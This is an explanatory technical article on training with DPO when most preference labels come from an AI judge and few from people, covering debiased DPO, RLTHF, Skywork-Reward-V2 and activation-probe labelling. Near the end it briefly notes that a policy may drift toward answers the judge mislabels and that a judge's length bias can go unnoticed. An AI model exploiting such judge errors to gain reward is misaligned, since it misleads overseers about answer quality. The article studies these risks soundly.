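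This reward doesn't shrink as the margin grows, unlike the push from an ordinary DPO pair. A large network could therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising the few pairs on which the judge and people disagreed. Xia and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming that rewards are bounded. They also limited memorisation by training for only two or three passes through the data on the summary and film-review tasks.

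The weights matter when the human-labelled answers come from a different generator. If $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ wrote the answers in the AI-labelled set and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ those in the human-labelled set, then

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

A pair counts for more if its answers are typical of the AI-labelled set. For example, if $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is twice as likely as $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. Long answers make these weights unstable. If $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ gives every token a probability 1% higher than $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ does, two answers of 200 tokens each produce a weight of about 54, and a handful of such pairs could dominate the correction. A developer who reuses an old human dataset may also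 have to estimate $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$.

Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall from the ideal one is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right]$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the policy, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the probabilities and weights, and the last term comes from errors in estimating the weights. A judge that disagrees on 10% of pairs instead of 40% shrinks the middle term as much as collecting four times as many human labels.

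### What the experiments tested

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the trusted labels in their datasets to imitate an AI judge. They then restored the original labels on a random 20% of the pairs. In another experiment, on dialogue, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the AI labels and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, stood in for people.

The table gives win rates in per cent. For film reviews, a sentiment classifier compared the policy with the starting model. For the other tasks, a language model compared the policy's answers with reference answers, and the figures are for the less random of two sampling settings.

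| Training | Film reviews | Summaries | Dialogue | Dialogue, small model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 47.8 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| DPO on pooled labels | 83.9 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 72.3 |
| Debiased DPO | 93.3 | 78.8 | 67.1 | 79.1 |
| DPO on trusted labels only | 96.1 | 80.4 | 68.0 | 83.7 |

The correction beat pooling every time. In the first three columns, it closed between 77% and 92% of the gap between pooled and trusted labels, but those columns use random flips, which are label noise rather than the label bias the method was designed to correct. With a real model's errors, in the last column, it closed about 60%.

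The table also omits a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with trusted labels. The judges' labels differed from the trusted ones on about 40% of pairs. At that rate, the simpler estimate would have been more precise without any AI labels. Training a network on more pairs may have other benefits, but a developer needs this comparison to decide whether to use the AI labels.

The trusted "human" labels sometimes come from a model. GPT-4o-mini supplied them for film reviews, and Qwen3-30B did so for dialogue. In experiments with a debiased version of IPO, Qwen3-30B was instead the unreliable judge. The debiased version raised the win rate on summaries from 66.2% to 71.7%, and to 77.6% when human labels got extra weight. A simpler offline form of IPO reached 73.1% without any correction.

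### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

People can label the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong, instead of a random sample. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the results. They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores agreed with the labels. Where the scores strongly disagreed with a label, they flipped it without human review. People labelled the pairs next in the ranking, where the disagreement was milder or the reward model scored the two responses about equally.

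For the next round, the team kept the AI labels that the reward model found most convincing, left out many doubtful ones and repeated each human label several times. After a few rounds, the latest reward model relabelled the whole dataset for DPO. People had labelled 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each policy with the model before DPO:

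| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think RLTHF beat the fully human labels because it filtered out noisy ones. In another test, they pooled human and AI labels, adding human labels to a quarter of HH-RLHF without repeating them or removing doubtful AI labels. Five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%.

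These accuracies are surprisingly high for HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed only 63% of the time. If two equally reliable people agree that often, no method can correctly predict either person's choices more than about 76% of the time. So the team's test labels were probably cleaner than the original ones, and the gains may be smaller on ordinary data.

This kind of selection could also miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference too. It then agrees with the biased labels, so people never review those pairs. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check a sample of the most convincing labels, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data. That check would expose a judge that had misunderstood the task, but might miss a moderate preference for longer answers.

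Selected pairs also can't simply replace the random sample in Xia and colleagues' correction. The judge makes more mistakes on pairs picked for being difficult, so treating them as typical would overstate its error rate. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to choose texts for human annotation, notes that bias correction typically uses a random subset. Xu and colleagues only pooled their randomly placed human labels and didn't use them to estimate the judge's bias, so their comparison doesn't test the two approaches against each other.

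### Teaching the judge from human examples

Human labels can also improve the judge before it labels the rest of the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this approach on 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million to train reward models.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on pairs that people had checked. For each pair the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. They retrieved fewer for pairs it got right with low confidence. They then prompted a group of language models to judge each retrieved pair, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Each model judged the pair several times, and the team combined the judgments. In the second stage, language models and reward models processed the remaining millions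 of pairs without further human work.

Tests on a single round measured how much each part added to the reward model's average benchmark score. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking added 2.3. Showing the models similar human-labelled examples when they labelled pairs added 0.9 points, less than human checking, but the examples can be reused on millions of pairs.

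How people labelled also made a large difference. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when they also had notes on what the user seemed to want and how to judge that particular pair, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and language models to check the answers. The same annotators labelled a different but similar subset each time. Reward models trained on the three subsets before the test differed by up to 0.6 points, so only the first gain is small enough to be explained by differences between the subsets.

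A language model wrote the first draft of those notes, so the AI helped shape the human labels used to guide it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines may also miss minority preferences. They trained reward models rather than a DPO policy, although the same labels could be used for DPO.

Another option is to train the judge on the human comparisons. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, DPO on human preferences raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at predicting people's choices by 10.3 points in one condition and 19.2 in another. The trained model beat every untrained frontier judge, but its accuracy was still only 50.5% and 55.8% on a three-way choice between the two answers and a tie. Such a judge may work well for a narrow task and still give many wrong labels.

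### Spreading labels through the model's activations

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use human labels and no AI judge in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They run each answer through a language model and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Activations for chosen and rejected answers overlap considerably but have different averages.

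The researchers use 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The probe then scores both answers in each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and the higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. On HH-RLHF, the probe agreed with the existing labels 57% to 62% of the time. When the same kinds of models were asked to judge the pairs in words, they agreed with the labels 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. On Nectar, another preference dataset, the largest model's written verdicts matched 89.9% of the labels, so a probe isn't always necessary.

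With only 500 human labels, DPO on the probe's 50,000 labels beat DPO on those 500 alone for four of the five models. The result was clearest for Qwen3-14B, which won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. The probe's labels lost their advantage somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. Qwen3-14B trained on the probe's labels won only 31.6% of comparisons against the version trained on all 50,000 original labels, and lost 65.6%.

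Galatolo and Beloucif compared DPO with IPO, KTO and a related method called CPO, and concluded that DPO was the most sensitive to label noise. On HH-RLHF, DPO had the largest gap between training on the original labels and training on the probe's. But the ranking depends on the dataset. On UltraFeedback, KTO lost to the original labels more often than DPO did for all five models.

The paper's claim that IPO is the most robust method is doubtful given its other results. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in all ten comparisons. A method that does better with random labels may be damaging the model instead of coping with noise.

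Label smoothing made DPO less sensitive to wrong labels. It treats every label as having a fixed chance of being wrong, which gives the training loss a finite target. With Qwen3-0.6B, smoothing that assumed a 40% chance of error cut the share of comparisons it lost to the model trained on the original labels from 63% to 32.8%. Most of the improvement came from more ties, as wins rose only from 17% to 24.6%. Smoothing stops the policy from becoming too confident in wrong labels, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

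Most of these comparisons relied on an AI judge. Four people who compared 250 pairs of answers found the same general pattern.

### What the human labels must get right

All these methods extend a few human labels to many other pairs, and each relies on a different assumption about the pairs people never see.

| Method | Pairs that people label | Assumption about the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased DPO | A sample that the judge also labels | The judge makes similar errors on them |
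| RLTHF | Pairs where a reward model doubts the AI label | The labels it finds convincing are mostly right |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | A varied set, checked with outside tools | Judges can learn from similar examples |
| Activation probe | Up to 500 pairs | The model's activations separate good answers from bad in the same way |

None of the methods can correct a bias in the human labels. If annotators pick the longer answer 5 percentage points more often than they would after careful thought, debiased DPO reproduces that bias. Using fewer annotators makes their individual tastes matter more. In the worked example, each shared pair counts 20 times as much as an AI-labelled one, so it is worth having several people label each shared pair and checking who they are.

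The human labels also have to cover the same kinds of prompts as the AI labels. Suppose half the prompts ask for advice, where the judge chooses the longer answer 16 points too often, and half ask for facts, where it has no bias. If all 500 shared pairs are about facts, the developer finds no bias to correct. Xia and colleagues use weights to adjust for differences between answers, but they assume that the prompts come from the same distribution. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators skipped medical requests, so its labels couldn't show how a judge errs on medical advice.

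Even a random sample may be too small to measure the judge's bias in each subject. A sample of 500 pairs spread evenly over 20 subjects has only 25 pairs per subject. If the judge disagrees with people on 10% of pairs, its measured bias in any one subject has a standard error of about 6 points, so an 8-point bias could easily go undetected. A developer who suspects a problem in one subject can label more pairs there, but then has to reweight them when estimating the overall bias.

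Finally, the labels can go out of date as the policy changes. The policy may start to write answers that the judge mislabels in new ways, as in the experiments with invented rules, and shared pairs collected before training would contain no examples of them. Xia and colleagues' debiased IPO reweights the human-labelled pairs toward the current policy at each step, but reweighting cannot compensate for a kind of answer that people never labelled.

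The activation probe has a similar weakness. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest saving time by having the probe label pairs during training, using the policy's changing activations. But they found that on PRISM, whose participants come from many countries, chosen and rejected answers were harder to tell apart in models that had already had alignment training, so a probe fitted before DPO could become less accurate as DPO proceeds.

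The most direct remedy is to have both people and the judge label a fresh random sample of the policy's answers each round. At $1 to $10 per human label, 500 pairs would cost $500 to $5,000 a round, or several times that if more than one person labels each pair.
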